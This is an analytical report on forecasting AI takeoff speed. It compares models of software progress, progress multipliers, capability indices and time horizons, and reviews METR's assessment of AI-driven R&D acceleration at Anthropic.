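Additional skill may be worth less and less above the human range. Greenblatt says that in some fields, an AI 6 SDs better than the best person might not achieve much more. AI research seems not to be one of these fields, at least within the human range. But in a field of 2 million people, an AI 6 SDs above the best person would be further from that person than that person is from the median. Returns could drop sharply just above the human range, and comparisons between people wouldn't show it.

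Returns on any single task must eventually run out, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that greater intelligence mainly brings harder tasks within reach. It offers a guess that a gain of about 30 IQ points could raise the chance of solving a problem from under 5% to over 50%. The overall benefit then depends on how many valuable problems there are at each level of difficulty, which is unknown. The first AI to reach a new level may make many discoveries that are easy for it but that no person could have made, and later gains may be smaller.

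In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI Futures Project compares how fast research gets harder with how fast AI's research taste improves. With median settings and no improvement except in taste, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about returns, citing central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, though they stress how limited the data is.

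### Extrapolating from the human range

Greenblatt's alternative method uses the time AI takes to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, which avoids both OOMs and assumptions about brains. If crossing this gap takes two years of progress at the usual pace, another five years' worth would cover 2.5 more gaps. With a gap of 3 SDs, that is 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 that six OOMs provide. A SIAR has to be two gaps above the best researcher, so AI would reach that level after four of the five years' progress. If the original gap took three years of progress instead, five more would cover only 1.7 gaps, and AI would fall short (own arithmetic).

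The two-year figure is only an illustration, but there is some evidence to compare it with. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* adds human test results to a scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On technical and scientific tests, AI models passed skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. A straight-line projection shows them reaching the level of top performers by October 2027, roughly two years after they passed the experts.

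The top-performer level rests on only two results, from the top player on a test called GeoBench and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The order of the human groups also depends on the choice of tests. When the lab included common-sense questions, average people ranked above experts. Greenblatt's calculation would remain uncertain even if the two years were measured well, because AI was already speeding up research during that period, and two calendar years may have contained more than two years of progress at the earlier pace.

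## Years of progress, progress multipliers and calendar time

A forecaster has to assume a pace to turn an amount of progress into months. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need without AI, then divide by a speed-up. Davidson and Houlden estimate how long AI software takes to double and add up the doublings. A "year" of progress means something different in each method, so it is easy to make mistakes when converting between them.

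### Years of human work

Suppose a company has just built a superhuman coder (SC) but can't use AI to speed up its research. Its staff stays the same size, it gets no more chips, and it can't do a larger training run than the one that produced the SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the human-only time as the time this company would take to reach the next milestone.

For the step from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), they give a 15% chance that it takes no time, because the SC may already be an SAR. Otherwise, their median is 4 years. They expect about 2 years if people only have to build new training tasks, and about 5 if those tasks also need much more compute or if the gap turns out to be a scientific problem.

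They calculate the later steps with a formula. They assume that an AI equal to the company's median researcher takes 10 years of research at 2025 staffing levels, and that matching the best researcher takes 5 more. Total research then grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has to be twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, to about 34 years. That adds 19 years of human work. If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, reaching SIAR from there would take 60 more years of human work.

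For superintelligence (ASI), they use the same formula with a median of 1.5 further jumps of this size. This gives about 80 years (own arithmetic), while their simulation, which tries many values for each input, gives a median of 95 years.

The formula raises an uncertain number to a power, so the intervals are very wide. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but they can imagine software progress nearly stopping before ASI if compute doesn't grow.

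### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is how many times faster software improves with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks using only AI from 2024 or earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the company with a projected human workforce rather than its remaining staff, so that a company can't raise its multiplier just by firing people.

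They put the multiplier at 5 for an SC, based on a list of ways in which fast, cheap coding would help:

- concentrating compute on the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times)
- running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times)
- wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2 times)
- running more informative experiments (1.1 to 1.5 times)

After a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, the product is 5.8.

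The same kind of list gives a multiplier of 417 for an SAR, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this as too high and use 25, based on two calculations from surveys. One starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast. Each researcher then has only a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, and they estimate that this would cut the gain to 22% of 30, or about 7. (Their formula gives 26%, or about 8.) Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. The lack of diversity then removes about half, leaving 26.

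They use a progress multiplier of 250 for a SIAR, which their survey suggests is about 10 times better than an SAR, and 2,000 for ASI.

The method that gives the 5 also gives 417 one milestone later, which Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge is a weakness. The difficulty isn't specific to their forecast. METR (2026), in a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, identifies the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the feedback loop.

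### Dividing by a rising multiplier

Dividing 4 human-only years by 5 gives 9.6 months from SC to SAR, and dividing by 25 gives 1.9 months. The forecast should be between the two, because the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it rises exponentially, by the same percentage for each equal part of the work.

Dividing each human-only year of work by the multiplier at its midpoint reproduces the calendar time. The multiplier is about 6 in the middle of the first year, so that year's work takes 2.0 months. It is about 9, 14 and 20 in the middle of the next three, so they take 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 months, for a total of 4.8 months. The table applies the same method to all three steps. The two columns of division are this report's own arithmetic.

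| Step | Human-only time (80% interval) | Multiplier | Divided by the starting multiplier | Divided by the rising multiplier | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), or none | 5 to 25 | 9.6 months | 4.8 months | 3.6 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 4.6 months | 1.9 months | 1.9 months |

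The last two rows match the published figures, but the first doesn't because the division leaves out the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4 and the calendar time to about 4 months, which rounds to the published 0.3 years (own arithmetic).

The median times for the individual steps add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is thirteen months. The whole takeoff's median is longer because each step has some chance of taking years, and a single slow step is enough to make the whole takeoff slow.

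Kokotajlo and Lifland give 56 years as the upper end of the 80% interval for SAR to SIAR, which looks like a mistake. At these multipliers, 380 human-only years would take about six years (own arithmetic), which also fits their interval for the SIAR date, ending in 2034.

Forecasters can disagree about the distance and the multiplier separately. For the same forecast, professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of 11.5 human-only years from SAR to SIAR, fewer than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but expected the step to take longer, at one year. That implies an average multiplier of roughly 12, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians imply about 64 (own arithmetic).

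### Adding up software doublings

After full automation, Davidson and Houlden track software progress in doublings rather than milestones. A doubling is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the idea with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes three months and the third takes four and a half, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. With no limit on software efficiency, there would be infinitely many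 doublings within eight months.

The full model has two rules, which apply after every doubling:

- next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))
- next *r* = current *r* − (starting *r* ÷ *N*)

As before, *r* is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, and *p* measures how much adding parallel labour helps. *N* is the number of doublings between ASARA and the best software that the available compute could ever run. Under the second rule, *r* falls steadily and reaches zero at that limit.

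Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that ASARA makes software progress 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. At 8 times the speed, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

Most of Davidson and Houlden's evidence points to a speed-up of more than 8 times. Surveys of researchers suggest 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question. A simple economic model gives 15, because having researchers think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by 5.5, and having 30 times as many of them multiplies it by a further 2.8. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI may have made the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

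The table shows this report's own calculation of a run at the median values: *r* starts at 1.2, *p* is 0.3, and software is 11 years of total AI progress from its limits. The run assumes four software doublings a year and that software supplies half of total progress. One year of total progress therefore equals eight software doublings, and 11 years equal 88, which is the value of *N*.

| Doubling | *r* | Length | Time since ASARA | Total AI progress so far |
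|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0.4 months | 0.1 years |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 days | 0.7 months | 0.3 years |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 days | 1.1 months | 0.4 years |
| 10th | 1.08 | 9.0 days | 3.3 months | 1.3 years |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 5.0 months | 2.0 years |
| 24th | 0.89 | 9.4 days | 7.3 months | 3.0 years |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 days | 11.7 months | 4.4 years |

At these values, the acceleration after ASARA is mild, and most of the gain comes from the initial jump. Software progress starts at 8 times its recent pace, peaks at about 11 times after five months, and is below 6 times by the end of the year.

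The result therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up. The first year would contain only 1.1 years of total progress if the initial speed-up were 2 instead of 8, and 6.7 years if it were 32 (own arithmetic).

Davidson and Houlden run the model many times with different values. They also try a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years while compute grows. This version starts with a higher *r* and with software further from its limits, because it begins before ASARA.

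| Chance of fitting in | Main model | Gradual version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within a year | 57% | 59% |
| 3 years of progress within four months | 41% | 48% |
| 10 years of progress within a year | 18% | 32% |
| 10 years of progress within four months | 12% | 24% |

The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes between the versions, but the chance of ten years' progress nearly doubles. Forecasts of extreme takeoffs depend more on assumptions about *r* and the limits of software, which have the weakest evidence. A third version, which allows for the time needed to train new models, gives nearly the same results as the main one.

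Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply a median *r* of about 4, well above 1.2. Davidson mostly estimates *r* from how much less compute newer methods need to match an old result, and then doubles the estimate to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this adjustment is too small, because old methods might never have reached some of those abilities with any amount of compute. Their objection is reasonable, but nobody has a good way to measure such gains, so it doesn't lead to a better estimate.

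### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limits of software lie 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training efficiency beyond ASARA. They reach this range in two stages, using the human brain as a reference point.

They estimate that a human's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations and assume that training ASARA takes about 10²⁸. If ASARA and a human are equally capable for a given amount of runtime compute, ASARA's training is 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They widen this estimate to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

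They then ask how much better than the brain a learning system could be, and multiply several possible gains:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on the design | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
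| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The product is between 4 and 14 OOMs, but they lower the top of the range to 10 because some of these gains may overlap. Adding the two stages gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

The largest gain in the table relies on a rule for how much data a language model should have for its size, and the brain may not follow that rule. Davidson and Houlden call the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty". They also point out that the estimated gains far exceed anything in the historical record. The largest historical gain they cite is a 100-fold increase over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

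Other forecasters use much tighter limits. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, by default allows software to become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was in early 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this limit is far too low. At Forethought's rate of one OOM a year, it would allow only four years of progress, and developers would use up part of that before ASARA (own arithmetic). Ten years of progress in one year would then be impossible, however fast the research went.

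### Software progress and total progress

Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software. So if software progress becomes eight times as fast but compute stops growing, AI as a whole improves only four times as fast, and three years of total progress require six years' worth of software progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers cover only software, so readers have to halve them before comparing them with Forethought's headline forecast. If compute is fixed, a superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 gives 2.5 years of total progress per calendar year. Without this conversion, two forecasts can look further apart than they are.

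The conversion also depends on whether compute is growing. In one of the surveys behind the SAR multiplier, researchers guessed that overall AI progress would go about 5 times as fast if their company had 30 fast copies of everyone. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to get 10 for software. But the survey asked people to assume that compute kept growing, so compute would still supply its usual half-year of progress each year. Software would have to supply the other four and a half years, which is 9 times its usual contribution (own arithmetic). The difference is small here, but it matters more at low multipliers. To double the pace of overall progress, software would have to go 3 times as fast if compute kept growing, and 4 times as fast if it didn't.

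Software's share of progress is uncertain. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software accounts for about 60% of progress. Three years of total progress would then equal five years of software progress instead of six (this report's calculation).

### Compute that keeps growing

Forethought's main model leaves out the usual growth of compute, which contributes half a year of progress per year. The simplest correction is to add 0.5 years of progress per calendar year, so a forecast of 4 years of progress in one year becomes 4.5.

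Davidson gave this as a conservative estimate in an online discussion of the forecast. The true effect is probably larger, because extra compute also speeds up software research. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling of compute eventually leads to one extra doubling of software, so compute growth adds about a full year of progress instead of half a year.

If *r* is above 1, compute has a greater effect on timing. Davidson estimated that tripling compute might make the later part of the takeoff two to three times as fast. A company might then fit ten years of progress into six months instead of twelve. But software progress slows quickly once *r* falls below 1, so after the full twelve months the company might have made only about eleven years of progress. Growing compute can therefore matter a lot to a forecast of the time to reach a milestone, but little to a forecast of the progress made in a year.

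### The baseline for a year of progress

Forethought's "year of progress" is a year at the average pace of 2020 to 2024. Readers who take it to mean a year at the pace of the past twelve months will misread the forecast if AI progress has sped up since 2024. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in late 2026, about twice the historical pace, one calendar year would bring about two of Forethought's years of progress.

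Other models start from different baselines. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts software improvement at fivefold a year in January 2026, and assumes that AI was already speeding up research by 1.33 to 2 times. Forethought's six-month doubling time for training efficiency implies a fourfold improvement a year. If the two models measure software in the same way, a year of software progress at METR's January 2026 rate equals about 1.2 years at Forethought's rate (own arithmetic).

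A progress multiplier also depends on its baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the speed of research with what people could achieve without any AI from after 2024. If AI already makes software research 1.7 times as fast, research would reach their multiplier of 5 at only about three times its current speed (own arithmetic).

The largest mistake of this kind would be to treat human-only years as years of progress. The three steps from SC to ASI add up to 118 human-only years at the medians, but this does not mean that *AI 2027* fits 118 years of progress into thirteen months. In a rough comparison with their own forecast, Davidson and Houlden put the distance from ASARA to superintelligence at only about ten years of progress.

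Recent years and human-only years differ because companies kept adding staff and compute between 2020 and 2024, while the hypothetical human-only company can add neither. Its discoveries also get harder to find over time. Most of the 118 years come at the end, when people would be trying to improve AI that was already far better at research than they were.

### Speed-ups that fade

If AI permanently doubles research productivity, software won't necessarily keep improving twice as fast. AI Futures Project mistakenly assumed it would in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which forecast when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland's colleagues there found the error, and AI Futures Project says it hadn't realised it was making the assumption.

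The assumption fails because faster research also uses up the easier ideas faster. Suppose research effort has been growing just quickly enough for software to double every three months, and AI then permanently makes research twice as productive. At Forethought's median values, software progress is twice as fast at first, but only 1.33 times as fast as it would have been without AI after one year, and 1.14 times after two. Software's lead over where it would have been without AI eventually levels off at about four doublings, or one year of progress at the original rate (own arithmetic, ignoring the limits of software).

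The multiplier has to keep rising for software to keep improving twice as fast. It may do so in a takeoff, since better software means more and better AI researchers. It rises fast enough if and only if *r* is above 1.

In its December 2025 model, AI Futures Project corrected the error and lowered its estimate of AI's effect on research before the SC. Together these changes delayed the median SC date by about two years. About half of the reduction in AI's estimated effect came from fixing a bug in how the old model filled in multipliers between the present and the SC.

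The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast avoids this mistake. Its human-only times get longer from one step to the next, so they already allow for ideas getting harder to find. It is therefore reasonable to divide those times by a multiplier, but not to multiply the recent pace of progress by the same number and extend it for years.

### More code and faster research

Forecasters want to measure the progress multiplier directly, but companies mostly publish figures for parts of the research process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

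Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that the eightfold increase raises researchers' output by a factor of about 2.8. The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the rest. Under these assumptions, output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of 8 to the power 0.5.

This figure hardly depends on how easily code can replace other kinds of work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved time from coding to other tasks. AI would then have to make coding about 23 times as fast to explain the extra code, and researchers would be 2.75 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, researchers would have spent far more of their time coding, so AI would only have to make coding about 5 times as fast, and they would be 2.9 times as productive.

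The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an experiment in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. Adjusting for this as well lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code just because it has become easy or fun.

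Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might have very little value. The eightfold increase would then shrink to about 2.7-fold, and researchers would be only about 1.6 times as productive (own arithmetic, using Kwa's simplest model).

More productive researchers still need compute for their experiments, so research speeds up by less than their productivity does. Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule that research speed rises with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Rush's figures make it about 1.3 times as fast (own calculation). Doubling research speed would require researchers to be 3.5 times as productive, and Kwa thinks AI would have to do more than 90% of the coding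 for that to happen.

If the 1.8 applies to software progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, total AI progress is about 1.4 times as fast (own arithmetic). The same company could therefore report that AI had multiplied its output by 8 (counting code), 2.8 (researchers' productivity), 1.8 (software progress) or 1.4 (total AI progress).

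## Benchmark indices and time horizons as measures of the pace

Forecasters can measure the pace of AI development by the work that goes into it, using lines of code or researchers' productivity, or by how fast new models improve. To measure improvement, they need to be able to score a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same scale.

No single benchmark lasts long enough to measure the pace of AI progress over many years. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating.

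### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers developed to compare people who sat different tests. Each model has an ability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

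A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that this works even if each model has scores on only some of the benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared through other models that have benchmarks in common with both.

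The method gives only relative distances, so Epoch AI has to choose where the scale starts and how big a point is. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best models have recently gained 16.6 points a year. At that rate, gaining one point takes about three weeks (own arithmetic).

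On any one benchmark, each extra point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor. If ten points took a model from 50% to 90%, another ten would take it only to 98.8% (own arithmetic). The index, unlike raw percentages, allows for this flattening near the top of a test. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, MMLU scores rose by less than 4 percentage points, while index scores in Epoch AI's table rose by nearly 12 points.

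An index is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring acceleration. To say that progress has sped up, a forecaster has to assume that the step from 150 to 160 is as big as the step from 120 to 130, which depends on the formula and the choice of tests. Older scores are also very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, a range wider than a year's progress at the recent rate, while the interval for GPT-5 Pro is less than 5 points wide.

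Index points can be converted into orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, using the same assumptions about past growth as before. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, one OOM equals about 14 points. His forecast of six OOMs is then about 83 points, or four times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If effective compute has grown 45-fold a year instead, six OOMs are only about 60 points (own arithmetic). Today's benchmarks would probably be too easy to measure either gain.

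### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure acceleration at one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

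METR also saw measurements from several stages of training, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capability index, which includes internal tests.

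| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

According to METR, the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

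The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest type of model, and otherwise no change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier safety documents, to 1.9.

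A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart, on which AECI had recently risen by about 29 points a year, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data quite well. For a takeoff forecast, a jump from one larger model matters less than a lasting change in pace, because there is no reason to expect another such jump every few months.

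METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the speed-up from AI was about 1.7 times (own arithmetic), which matches Lifland and colleagues' figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI working without human help couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

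The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another cause in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't start rising faster until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the pace would have changed once and might not change again.

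METR had much better data than its critics for deciding between these explanations, but readers can't check its reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

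Bot Mutiny also reports some problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

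The published scores are reasonable evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up. They are much weaker evidence of why it sped up, so the 80% figure depends almost entirely on METR's judgement.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when more capable models need stronger safeguards, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic reaches it when both of these conditions hold:

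- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's result can't settle whether Anthropic has met the first condition, because the two baselines differ. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, that baseline is too fast for Anthropic's test and the true speed-up is more than 1.9 times. If Anthropic sustained an even faster pace before then, the speed-up is smaller. The factor of two applies to overall progress, so AI doesn't have to double the pace by itself.

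In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

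METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought, based on METR's assessment, that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The word "expects" in the first condition allows this. It makes the threshold useful as an early warning, but it also means that the date of Anthropic's declaration isn't the date when AI doubled the pace.

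### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers can do. The argument goes as follows:

1. Overall progress comes from training compute and better software. Compute is not growing faster than before, so software must account for the whole increase, and must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
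2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, AI has to help even more to keep it going, so the increase in labour is now perhaps 10 times.
4. As AI improves further, it will speed researchers up by more, and they will improve AI faster still.

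Here "10 times" means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. This is a bigger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, because people in a team have to coordinate. Informal reports from Anthropic staff give a similar figure, about 12 times.

The first step follows from simple arithmetic if software used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress (own calculation). The second step depends more on its assumption. Under Greenblatt's rule, in which research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4. In METR's February 2026 timelines model, the power is at most 0.35, so labour would have to increase at least 7 to 23 times (own arithmetic). A low power therefore implies that AI has already added more labour, but also that further increases in labour will speed up research less.

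Kwa's estimate, based on how much code Anthropic's engineers wrote in the second quarter of 2026, was much lower, at about 2.5 times. AI may have become far more useful in the following months, but the staff reports may also be too high, or something other than AI may have caused part of the acceleration.

The conclusion that superintelligence could arrive within a year depends mostly on the fourth step. The table below shows how much, assuming that superintelligence is ten years of progress away at the old pace and that the pace doubled over the past year. The ten-year figure comes from Forethought's comparison, which starts from fully automated AI research, so the true distance from late 2026 may be longer. The calculations are this report's own, not Cotra's.

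| What happens to the pace next | Time for ten years of progress |
|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 5 years |
| It doubles every calendar year | 2.2 years |
| It rises by the same percentage with every year's worth of progress | 1 year |

The last row describes compounding. A year's worth of progress took twelve months at the start of the past year and six at the end. If each additional year's worth of progress raises the pace by the same percentage, about 65%, that time keeps falling at the same rate and reaches zero after one more year. Progress can't become infinitely fast, since experiments and training runs take time, but under this rule ten more years' worth of progress would take just under twelve months.

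The result also depends heavily on the measured speed-up. If the pace rises by a factor of *m* in a year, the same rule reaches its limit after another 1/(*m* − 1) years. That is 1.1 years for METR's main estimate of 1.9, 2.5 years for the estimate of 1.4 that includes all developers, and 0.5 years if the true figure is 3 (own arithmetic).

A pace that keeps rising would be evidence of compounding, but METR's main estimate compares only the average rates before and after October 2025. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores as roughly a straight line on each side of the change. A year of noisy scores can't rule out a pace that is still rising, but it gives little support for choosing the last row of the table over the first. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

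Reaching an earlier milestone requires less compounding. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line and found that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Extending the staff's reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the median later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those runs than in most of the others.

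### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures progress in hours of human work instead of points. METR records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An AI with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, however long the AI takes.

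A time horizon is easier to picture than an index point, but it doesn't show when AI could replace a worker. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% success fails about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, and an employee who failed that often would soon be dismissed. Ordinary jobs also involve vague goals and background knowledge that self-contained tests leave out. The same model's horizon at 80% success would be shorter, so two horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

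A time horizon is also hard to convert into a milestone. The original AI Futures Model used time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder (AC). In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, AI Futures Project says this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less progress than the one before.

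METR's February 2026 note shows how much this second disagreement matters. The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" determines whether successive doublings get easier or harder, and changing it alone could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa, who wrote the note, suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the factor's value.

A simple example shows the effect. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and the next doubling takes seven months. Seven doublings bring it to about one working year, and fourteen to about 130 working years (own arithmetic, assuming 2,000 hours per working year).

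| Each doubling takes | Time to a horizon of 1 working year | Time to a horizon of 130 working years |
|---|---|---|
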